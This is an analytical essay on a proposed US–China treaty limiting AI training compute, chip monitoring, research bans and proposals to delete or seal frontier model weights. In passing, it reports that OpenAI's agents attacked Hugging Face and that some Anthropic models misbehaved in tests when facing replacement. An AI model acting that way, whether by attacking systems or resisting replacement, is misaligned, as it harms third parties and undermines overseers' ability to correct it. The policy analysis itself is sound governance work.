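The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 sets limits that two hostile governments could check. A company's decision to postpone a training run, by contrast, gives a rival government almost nothing to inspect. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with present methods. They want to postpone it until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would run the agreement together, and each could veto decisions made by the agreement's technical staff.

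### The thresholds, and the models that already exist

| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
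| Further training of a model made before the treaty | Forbidden above 10^23 FLOP |

Before a training run in the middle band, inspectors would see the code and the training data, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission. The drafters would prefer to limit capability itself, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

People could keep using every model that existed when the treaty took effect. By the drafters' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these were open-weight models, which no government could recall. The limit on further training would stop anyone from improving existing models much. The limit applies to each run, so negotiators would have to decide whether several shorter runs on the same model count as one.

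The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That is about 100 times the draft's limit. The draft would forbid runs of that size, which a freeze would still allow. For some years, new models would probably be weaker than existing ones, and a company that lost its best model could not lawfully replace it.

The cap would make existing models very valuable, and American companies own most of the strongest ones. A country without a strong model could never train its own. Pakistan similarly complains that a ban on new fissile material would leave India with the larger stockpile.

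The exemption for existing models also depends on the drafters' judgement that the models of 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That judgement is harder to defend now that AI does much of the research at the companies that build it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later MIRI paper, argues that once running a model can speed up the creation of superintelligence, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train its successors. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would have far more places to watch.

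### Finding the chips

The draft would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be moved to a declared site or monitored where it is. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them to run permitted models. The main text allows 120 days for this. A more detailed plan in an appendix starts with the largest sites and gives the smallest ones two years.

| Size of site, in H100s | Days needed to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
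|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |

The deadlines roughly match the time each site would need to complete a forbidden training run. Inspectors can therefore leave small sites until later, as long as 10^24 FLOP remains the right limit.

Large sites are easy to find. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and official sales records would not show where those chips went.

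New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. China is building its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last. The draft would require any factory that inspectors could not monitor to stop making AI chips.

The draft could also shrink the world's stock of AI chips. These chips typically last only a few years, so the stock would fall if the United States and China jointly set a low enough limit on yearly production. The drafters also considered scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to break the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters decided against scrapping them because people would lose access to existing models, and because they believe monitoring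 can work.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have counted the chips still need to know whether the chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. The draft lists several ways to find out. Inspectors could live at the site, install cameras, and measure its power use and network traffic. The operator could also declare every job the chips had run, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results matched.

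One of the more promising checks relies on the fact that, with the methods of 2025, chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips running one. If inspectors allow only slow cables between groups of chips, the site can still serve customers but can't train a large model. This would stop working if engineers learned to train over slow connections, so the draft bans research on that too. Barnett also warns that new methods may make training and running harder to tell apart.

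Governments could already put inspectors, cameras and power meters into declared sites, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. Chips that report or restrict their own use are still at the research stage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to secure them against a government willing to cheat but afraid of being caught, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared. Until such chips exist, inspectors have to be on site. If on-site inspection gives too little assurance, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is simple to check, but users would lose access to existing models, which the treaty is meant to avoid.

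Verification is weakest at military sites. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive places because no army will let a rival's inspectors look through its computers, so a government that wanted to cheat would presumably do it there.

### Limits on research

Because better methods let a developer do more with the same compute, the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It bans work on better AI chips as well. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.

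These bans would be much harder to check than the limits on training. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), developers used less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models. The treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without telling inspectors. Larger experiments would be easier to detect, and researchers need them because many ideas that work in small tests fail at full scale.

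Inspectors would therefore have to watch people. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, rewards for whistleblowers, auditors inside companies and AI tools that read a company's code for signs of forbidden work. Some are not ready to use. The number of people who can advance the frontier is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands, so tracking most of them is at least conceivable. But AI agents, which a government can copy without hiring anyone, are taking over more of the research.

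Many people would object to such bans even if inspectors could enforce them. The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that a government could abuse the power to monitor researchers. They answer that controlling superintelligence would give a company or government far more power than this. Only people who already think superintelligence is near will find that answer persuasive. The drafters' precedents for restricting research include American nuclear secrecy rules, which classify information about weapons design from the moment anyone thinks of it, and controls on cryptography that lasted until 1996.

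### Why a fixed cap weakens

If researchers keep finding better methods, a fixed limit on compute permits stronger models every year, much as the 1972 freeze on missile launchers permitted more warheads. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *k* each year. To hold capability level, a cap that starts at C₀ must fall after *t* years to:

C(t) = C₀ / k^t

Estimates of *k* differ enormously. The draft uses an older figure of 3. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about 10, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives about 10, the median of results ranging from 2 to 400, but calls its own method quite unreliable. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute anyone has used to match a level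 that others had already reached. At the low end, Gundlach finds only 1.6 in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* when data and model size stay the same.

| *k* | Source | Cap needed after two years to match 10^24 FLOP today | Years until 10^24 FLOP does what 10^26 does today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 3.9 × 10^23 | 9.8 |
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^22 | 2.0 |
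| 60 | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 |

If *k* is 10, then after two years the ban would need to start at 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no monitoring. A site with 16 H100s can do that much training in about a week. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, and eventually inspectors would be looking for equipment that many small businesses own.

The high estimates are probably more relevant to a treaty than Gundlach's, because a violator would use better data and copy from stronger models, and Gundlach's figure excludes most of the gains from doing so. Existing models would stay in use under the draft, so a violator could always copy from them. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities using 3 percent of the training compute. But estimates based on benchmarks may be too high, since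 developers often train their models to do well on those tests.

There is also good reason to think that a cap would lower *k*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that, if this is right, the gains would have been much smaller had compute not grown. But the finding comes from tiny experiments, and applying it to modern training runs means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

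The research bans are meant to lower *k* further. Scher guesses that making the work illegal would cut the effort behind it by 90 to 99 percent. If progress, counted in factors of ten, slows in proportion, a 90 percent cut would turn a *k* of 10 into 10^0.1, or about 1.26, and the two years in the table would become 20. This estimate is optimistic, because the first researchers in a field usually achieve more than later ones, and AI agents could replace some of the people who leave. Still, the draft's cap could last for decades only if the research bans largely worked.

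The cost of running a finished model is also falling, but for partly different reasons. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Better algorithms account for a factor of about 3, and the rest comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. These figures don't belong in the formula above, because a model that is cheaper to run is not necessarily cheaper to train. But more efficient running still matters to a treaty, because it lets the same chips run more copies of an existing model or run each copy longer on a problem.

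The draft allows the thresholds to be lowered. The head of the technical staff could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If *k* is anywhere near 10, the two countries would have to agree on a large cut every year, and either could weaken the treaty by refusing.

### How growing compute shortens the warning

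In Gan's model of a pause, a cap can also weaken even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. The follower starts six months behind, and the more chips it has added by the time it cheats, the sooner it catches up.

A simplified form of the model gives the catch-up time as:

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

G is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan sets the catch-up time at 12 months to begin with, which makes δ about 0.13 and δG/a about 3.9. Compute quadruples every year in the model, and Gan assumes that four times the compute doubles the speed of research. The ratio δG/a therefore halves every year:

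- At the start: ln(1 + 3.9) / 0.13 ≈ 12 months
- After one year: ln(1 + 1.95) / 0.13 ≈ 8.2 months
- After two years: ln(1 + 0.98) / 0.13 ≈ 5.1 months

The full model, in which research also speeds up as the follower's AI improves, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months. Under the same formula, removing chips that provide three quarters of the follower's compute at the start would halve its research speed and raise the 8.6 months to about 16.

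Gan uses catch-up times and the incentive to cheat to calculate how long the agreement can hold. In the example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered. If the other side detects cheating in time, the result is an open race. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 68 percent. Inspectors need to catch only about one attempt in three to deter it, but even that becomes more expensive as the catch-up time shrinks, so the agreement can hold only until month 18.9.

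The date changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can never start |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
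| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can never start |

Even if Gan's invented payoffs were right, an agreement that "holds" would fail to stop two out of three secret programmes, if anyone were reckless enough to start one. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in Gan's simulation a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the most advanced level first. When Gan replaces the invented risks with those of the underlying scenario, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would tolerate cheating rather than restart its own programme, so the follower could cheat without fearing a response.

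Compute may also be growing more slowly than the fourfold a year Gan assumes. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Under the MIRI draft, most of a country's chips would be under inspection, so a secret programme could use only the hidden ones. Gan's calculation better fits an open breakout, in which a government expels the inspectors and uses all its chips, as North Korea did with its reactor in 2002. The longer the chips had been accumulating, the less time other countries would have to react, so the draft's optional limit on chip production looks close to essential.

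### Sabotage and bombing as enforcement

If a government or company seemed to be building superintelligence, the draft treaty would have members first impose sanctions or appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If those steps failed, or if there was no time for them, any member could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The drafters cite the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They put the threat in writing because they think members are less likely to have to carry out a clear threat.

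This might deter a small country. It is much less believable against China or the United States, because both have nuclear weapons and a promise not to retaliate would mean little while missiles were hitting a data centre. The strikes on Iran destroyed thousands of machines, but they also caused outsiders to lose track of the uranium. An attack on a data centre could similarly destroy the chips but miss copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

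The threat could make a crisis more dangerous, too. Chips gathered into known sites are easier to disable, which the drafters count as an advantage. But a country planning to break the treaty could also use this to disable its rival's data centres before starting its own training run. A member may also attack on "credible evidence", and the United States and China would review the attack only afterwards. Their joint decisions require both to agree, so neither could expect a ruling against the other.

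### When the limits should end

The draft has no end date. Its authors would lift the restrictions after safety researchers had spent years solving the relevant problems and experts agreed that their methods worked. They might also wait for stronger controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored AI project. They do not say how to measure these conditions.

Finke proposes a term of five years instead. A new organisation would use that time to work out the conditions for raising the limits. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments still could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This postpones the hardest question until people know more, and governments may find a temporary limit easier to accept. But a government that wanted to race could apparently reject both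 the conditions and the extension, then wait for the limits to lapse.

Finke considers an easier test, the absence of serious AI incidents, and finds it inadequate. A quiet period under a cap is weak evidence of what would happen without the cap. Anyone who wanted to keep the cap could also manipulate the test by causing an incident.

The two plans also differ on how a country could leave early. Finke would require four months' notice, since the fastest builders have built a frontier data centre in about that time and members need to be free to respond if an outsider builds one. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice and expects the departing country to surrender or disable its larger groups of chips first. That would remove most of the danger if the country complied, but a country leaving in order to race would be unlikely to give up its chips.

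### Would China comply?

History supports the sceptics. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, and the scale became known only when a defector revealed it. The MIRI draft also relies on whistleblowers, who take a much greater risk in a one-party state. Its short-notice inspections, which resemble those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, require the agreement of both the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. This seems a serious flaw, and the draft does not discuss it.

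One reply is that the most serious cheating would be hard to hide. At the chip speeds the draft assumes, 10,000 hidden H100s would need about 117 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and the drafters think a site of that size is probably detectable. A site of 1,000 chips might escape notice but would need more than three years. There are enough smuggled chips to fill a large secret site many times over, but gathering them in one place would attract attention. This reply is fairly strong for the first year or two, but after that it weakens as *k* takes effect, because each year a smaller site can do the same work.

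China also has its own reasons to want a cap. It is behind, and without an agreement it may face an American superintelligence that it can't match. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so the United States and China would each run their own verification and receive everything the technical staff learned. China could sign out of self-interest and still be unhappy with the treaty, because it would have to accept permanently weaker models than the Americans have.

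In return, the draft offers China easier access to AI chips, which American sceptics will dislike. Chip sales between members would normally be approved, largely ending the American export controls. Chips sold to China would go to monitored sites. But if China later openly abandoned the treaty's limits, it would have far more compute than it has today. In Gan's model, the agreement also becomes harder to sustain as the two countries' computing power becomes more equal.

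The drafters accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They outline a staged approach that starts with joint declarations, followed by secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on high-consequence systems and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments would negotiate the ban itself only after these steps, and would test inspection methods during the same stage. The hotline they agreed on in September 2026 is an early step of this kind.

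Moving in stages gives each side time to see whether the other keeps small promises, but chips and better algorithms can spread in the meantime. Barnett classes the spread of chips as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible. The draft is now a year old. If *k* has been about 10, a training run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP can already produce a model that would have needed 10^25 FLOP when the drafters chose the limit. DeepSeek-R1 took less than half of that larger amount to train.

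## The proposal to destroy the weights of existing frontier models

The MIRI draft would let people keep every model that exists when it takes effect. A proposal from September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit, would instead have governments destroy the weights of some current models. Like the 2015 Iran deal, it starts from a target breakout time, which for AI would be the time a skilled, well-funded team needs to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one.

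### From breakout time to deletion

The argument for destroying weights is that AI models now help to build their successors, and each new frontier model speeds this work up a little, even if its developer uses it only internally. Going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous model should therefore take less time than going from 60 to 80 percent. A pause that permitted models at the 80 percent level might leave inspectors too little time to catch a violator, even if those models were harmless in themselves. Governments would then have to lower the permitted level and destroy the weights of any model above it.

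Under the proposal, a model is dangerous if it can recursively self-improve without human help, or can help someone attack people with a biological weapon. The proposal calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years. Its author thinks full recursive self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current pace, so a freeze at today's frontier would not be enough. The models to destroy would include at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. The author calls this list a gut instinct and accepts that a pause could still work with GPT-6 in use, though with less room for error.

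The target includes a large safety margin because nobody can predict AI progress well. Governments might need about a year to react to a violation. If they plan for three years and get only one, they can still respond, but if they plan for one year, they may get only four months.

The capability limit would also change. Suppose the best permitted model is Model 8, which is 20 percent more powerful than Model 7, and someone leaks a method that makes training 20 percent more efficient. The authority running the pause would consider ordering the destruction of Model 8. If someone released an open-weight model above the limit, deleting weights could not restore the old capability level, so the authority would reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold.

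This rule directly addresses the weakening of a fixed compute cap as methods improve. But it could make developers lose their best product because of a leak they had nothing to do with. It would also give a company with only Model 7 a reason to leak a method, since that could force its rival to destroy Model 8.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence for the first premise is METR's study of Anthropic, which gave METR unusually deep access. METR found that AI R&D at Anthropic had doubled in speed relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. However, METR discloses in its *Independent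 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reaches a compatible figure from public numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code per person as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives their speed-up as:

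U = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI tends to write longer code and people now ask for code they hardly need. Some colleagues at METR disagree with the method. The effect on overall progress is smaller, because research also needs chips. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

R = U^0.55 × C^0.45

R is the speed of research and C is the amount of computing power, both relative to a starting level. If C stays the same, a U of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

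The proposal depends on how much the newest models add to what their predecessors could do, which is harder to find out. Kwa's figures put code per person at Anthropic at 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026, when staff probably had a new model called Mythos Preview. R rose from about 1.3 to 1.6 under the two formulas, which suggests that going back to the older models would have slowed research by about a fifth. That may overstate the new model's contribution, since staff were also learning to use AI better.

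Other findings point to smaller effects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI has automated parts of it. A few weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two are hard to reconcile, though the report is better evidence than a remark in an interview. Anthropic wrote that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation and called this something of a puzzle.

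AI seems to help much more with engineering than with deciding what to try. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had not seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's gains, after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

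OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. But people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, the company reported that agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

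A better answer will be hard to get. METR (2026) explains that it is very difficult to run an accurate experiment comparing researchers with and without AI, and Kwa notes that developers' reluctance to work without it prevented one such trial. Epoch AI instead studied OpenAI's public Codex project. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8 percent of the days when a core contributor finished work, the output would have taken an engineer without AI more than 24 hours, up from 2 percent a year earlier. These estimates are an upper bound on the time saved, because the engineers would have built less without AI.

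So the first premise is probably true, with an effect somewhere between modest and a doubling. The strong form of the second premise, that the last stretch goes fastest, is less secure. OpenAI expects the tasks that AI does worst to become the main bottlenecks, and if those include research judgement, the last stretch could be slow. The weaker form, that a violator with less ground to cover needs less time, does not depend on acceleration.

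### Trading chips against models

The proposal suggests that a pause with GPT-6 and a given limit on chips might have the same breakout time as one with an older model and twice as many. Greenblatt's formula can illustrate this, under the following assumptions:

- Model A is the best today, B is one generation older and C is two generations older.
- An "unaided year" is the progress a leading developer would make in a year with its present chips and no AI help. The generations are one unaided year apart, and the danger lies three unaided years beyond A.
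- The models speed up researchers by factors of 3.5 (A), 2.4 (B) and 1.6 (C). The last two are close to Kwa's figures for early 2026 and late 2025, and the first is a guess.
- A violator has a full-sized team and all the chips it is allowed, but no hidden chips and no copy of a deleted model.
- It has to redo all the work that led to a deleted model. When it reaches the level of B or A, it gets that model's speed-up, but models stronger than A give it no further help.
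- Having fewer chips does not reduce the help that researchers get from AI.

With all its present chips, a violator starting from A works at about twice the unaided speed (3.5^0.55) and needs 1.5 years. A violator starting from B first needs about 0.6 years to get back to A. Halving the chips multiplies each of these times by 2^0.45, or about 1.37.

| Best permitted model | All present chips | Half | A quarter |
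|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |
| B (A deleted) | 2.1 years | 2.9 years | 4.0 years |
| C (A and B deleted) | 2.9 years | 4.0 years | 5.4 years |

In this example, deleting a generation of models adds about as much time as halving the number of chips. Governments could reach three years by keeping A and cutting chips to 22 percent of the present number, or by deleting A and cutting them to 46 percent. They probably could not reach three years by deletion alone, because nobody can delete the open-weight models. The best of these are six to eight months behind the frontier by the proposal's estimate, which puts them at about the level of B.

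Faster AI research makes some action more urgent, but it also reduces the time gained by deleting a model, as the table shows. If AI gave no help with research, a violator would need three years starting from A and four starting from B, so deleting A would gain a year. With AI's help, the deletion gains only about seven months, because the violator uses B to rebuild A.

The estimated times are probably too long, since a real violator would also use the stronger models it built along the way. The estimated effect of cutting chips may be too small, because AI agents run on chips, so a violator with a quarter of the chips could run fewer agents. Greenblatt's exponents are also rough, and nobody has tested them on cuts this large.

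A deletion without a limit on chips would leave developers with spare computing power. OpenAI saw something similar in August, when it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, one kind of training used 59 percent less computing power on Astra-class models, but increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. This evidence covers only one week at one company, but developers would probably also shift computing power to other models after a deletion. Cutting chips would hurt the public too. Customers would keep the best model, but its supply would fall and its price would rise.

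The AI Futures Project's nine-month wait before a model may help with AI research avoids both losses. It would slow down companies that obey it, but it would do little to lengthen breakout time, because a government breaking the agreement would also ignore this rule and start from A.

### Proving that a model is gone

Inspectors could confirm fairly well that a single copy had been erased. They would first calculate a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. Next they would run the file and compare its answers with those of the model on sale, to check that the company was not destroying a decoy. Then they would watch staff overwrite the file or shred the drives. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips with protected areas that could help show that the model being inspected is the one in use, but warns that existing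 chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state.

None of this would solve the completeness problem. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. A company that sells access to a model may keep copies in many data centres, some of which belong to other firms. It also has backups, snapshots from different stages of training, and compressed or specialised versions. Even an honest company could overlook one. Inspectors could read transfer logs and interview staff, but a company that meant to keep a copy would leave it out of the logs. As in Syria, inspectors could certify what they had seen destroyed but would have to guess whether anything remained.

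Stolen copies are a bigger problem, because the developer may not know about them. An intelligence service that had taken the weights would have no reason to disclose the theft.

An order to destroy a model's weights would have to say how closely a distilled model must be related to the original for the order to cover it. A hash of the original weights would not identify distilled models. Customers also hold huge numbers of answers from the original model, and a developer could use those to train another model.

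The people who built the model would still know how to build it. If the original team could repeat the lost year of work with a quarter of the effort, deleting A in the example would add less than two months to the breakout time instead of seven. Retraining would also take less compute as algorithms improved. The effect of a deletion would therefore soon fade without a cap on training compute and limits on research.

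Chip limits also make hidden copies of a model less useful. A copy on a few unmonitored chips could assist a handful of researchers, but it could not support a whole laboratory as agents do at OpenAI, where the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day in August. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping weights inside one secure data centre and monitoring every copy run there. This would have to begin before anyone had made copies elsewhere, so it suits future models better than those the proposal would delete.

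### What a deletion would cost

OpenAI argues that more capable models could help to secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. Deleting the weights would take such models from defenders, while attackers would keep their open-weight ones. Defenders managed without the newest models less than a year ago, as supporters could point out, but attackers also had weaker models then. Scientists would lose a useful tool, and nobody could repeat published experiments on the deleted models.

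Deleting the weights of only some frontier models would bring these drawbacks for little benefit. When the US government made Anthropic suspend its best models in June 2026, the company said that users could already reproduce the flagged weakness in rival systems, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. To be effective, a deletion order would have to cover every model of similar strength, including Chinese ones.

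In the example, a country that secretly kept model A while everyone else went back to model B would have a head start of about seven months. With only a quarter of the chips, the head start would be about 14 months, because its rivals would need longer to get back to A. Tight chip limits therefore give everyone more warning but also make a hidden copy more valuable. This is a serious problem for a plan that combines chip limits with destroying weights, though the cheater would still need 2.8 years to reach the dangerous level, and inspectors would have that long to notice.

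Destroying the weights would deprive safety researchers of some of the models they most need to study. For example, to find out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they need the model that ran those agents. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down at high levels of capability, when the risk is greater and the models are more useful for safety work. Deleting the weights would instead put the pause at a lower level. But the project accepts that more time at a lower level may be better if companies cannot protect their models from theft and distillation. This exception supports the September proposal, because American companies are roughly in that position now.

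### Sealed storage

Governments could lock the weights away instead of destroying them. The developer would encrypt the file, and the parties would split the key so that none of them could decrypt the file alone. Inspectors would watch staff erase the other known copies. The inspectors would then guard the encrypted copy with seals and cameras, as they guarded Iran's surplus centrifuges. If both governments agreed, safety researchers could run the model in a monitored building with no outside connection.

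The divided key is essential because a government that seized an unencrypted model could be using it the same day, whereas Iran would have needed many months to reinstall its centrifuges. Other countries would notice the broken seals at once, as they did in North Korea in 2002, but the violator would already be back at the level of A. With a divided key, it would have only a file it couldn't decrypt. The parties would need one or two spare shares of the key, since otherwise any holder could make the model permanently unrecoverable by destroying its share.

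Sealed storage reduces the advantage of having a hidden copy, though it does not help anyone find one. If governments discovered that a rival had kept A, they could open the vault and have A again within days. A company that expected to get its model back would also have less reason to hide a copy. These are strong arguments for storage over deletion, provided that the developer has given up its part of the key and all its other copies.

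The parties to an agreement would have to specify when the vault could be opened, a difficulty they would also face with any cap. The new organisation that Finke proposes to set the conditions of a cap could also set the terms for releasing stored models. If the parties never agreed on terms, the models would stay in storage permanently.

A government order to seal weights in storage, rather than delete them, would also let Anthropic keep its November 2025 commitment to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wanted to keep old models available for research and was concerned that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. But a company that intends to keep a model for decades has good reason to store backups in several places, which would give inspectors more copies to find.

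## Open-weight models: what cannot be taken back

Governments can seal or delete a model only if they can find its copies. They cannot find all the copies of an open-weight model, because nobody has a full list of who downloaded it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), but a copy still fits on an ordinary hard drive.

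A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair its safeguards or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the company permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. A rollback therefore cannot reduce the capabilities available to people below those of the best open-weight model, even if governments delete every closed one.

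### How far behind are the open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days have passed since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an overall index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

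Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

The gap also looks wider on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2,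 from the Chinese company Zhipu, to be about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, which Zhipu had released by October 2026, six to seven months behind. Given these results, three months is probably too low an estimate of the overall gap, and ten months too high.

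### How much a deletion could remove

The September 2026 proposal to destroy model weights listed Fable 5.1 among the models to be destroyed. Two months later, anyone could download a model with the same score on Raschka's index. Deleting Fable 5.1 now would probably achieve little, at least for the abilities the index measures.

Deleting every closed model would remove more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap by the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, with length meaning how long a skilled person would need. Closed models trained about 4.4 months earlier match today's open ones, and the task length for closed models has doubled every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks that are longer by a factor of:

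2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model could manage 12-hour tasks, the best open one could manage tasks of about seven hours. Deleting every closed model at that point would have cut the length of the longest task AI could manage by around 40 percent.

The cut would last about three months (3.9 × 4.4/5.5) before open models made up the difference, if their task length kept doubling every 3.9 months. It would probably last longer, because many developers of open models distil closed ones and would have nothing left to copy. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to close the gap if American companies merely stopped advancing. If a training cap applied to the developers of open models too, the cut could last as long as the cap.

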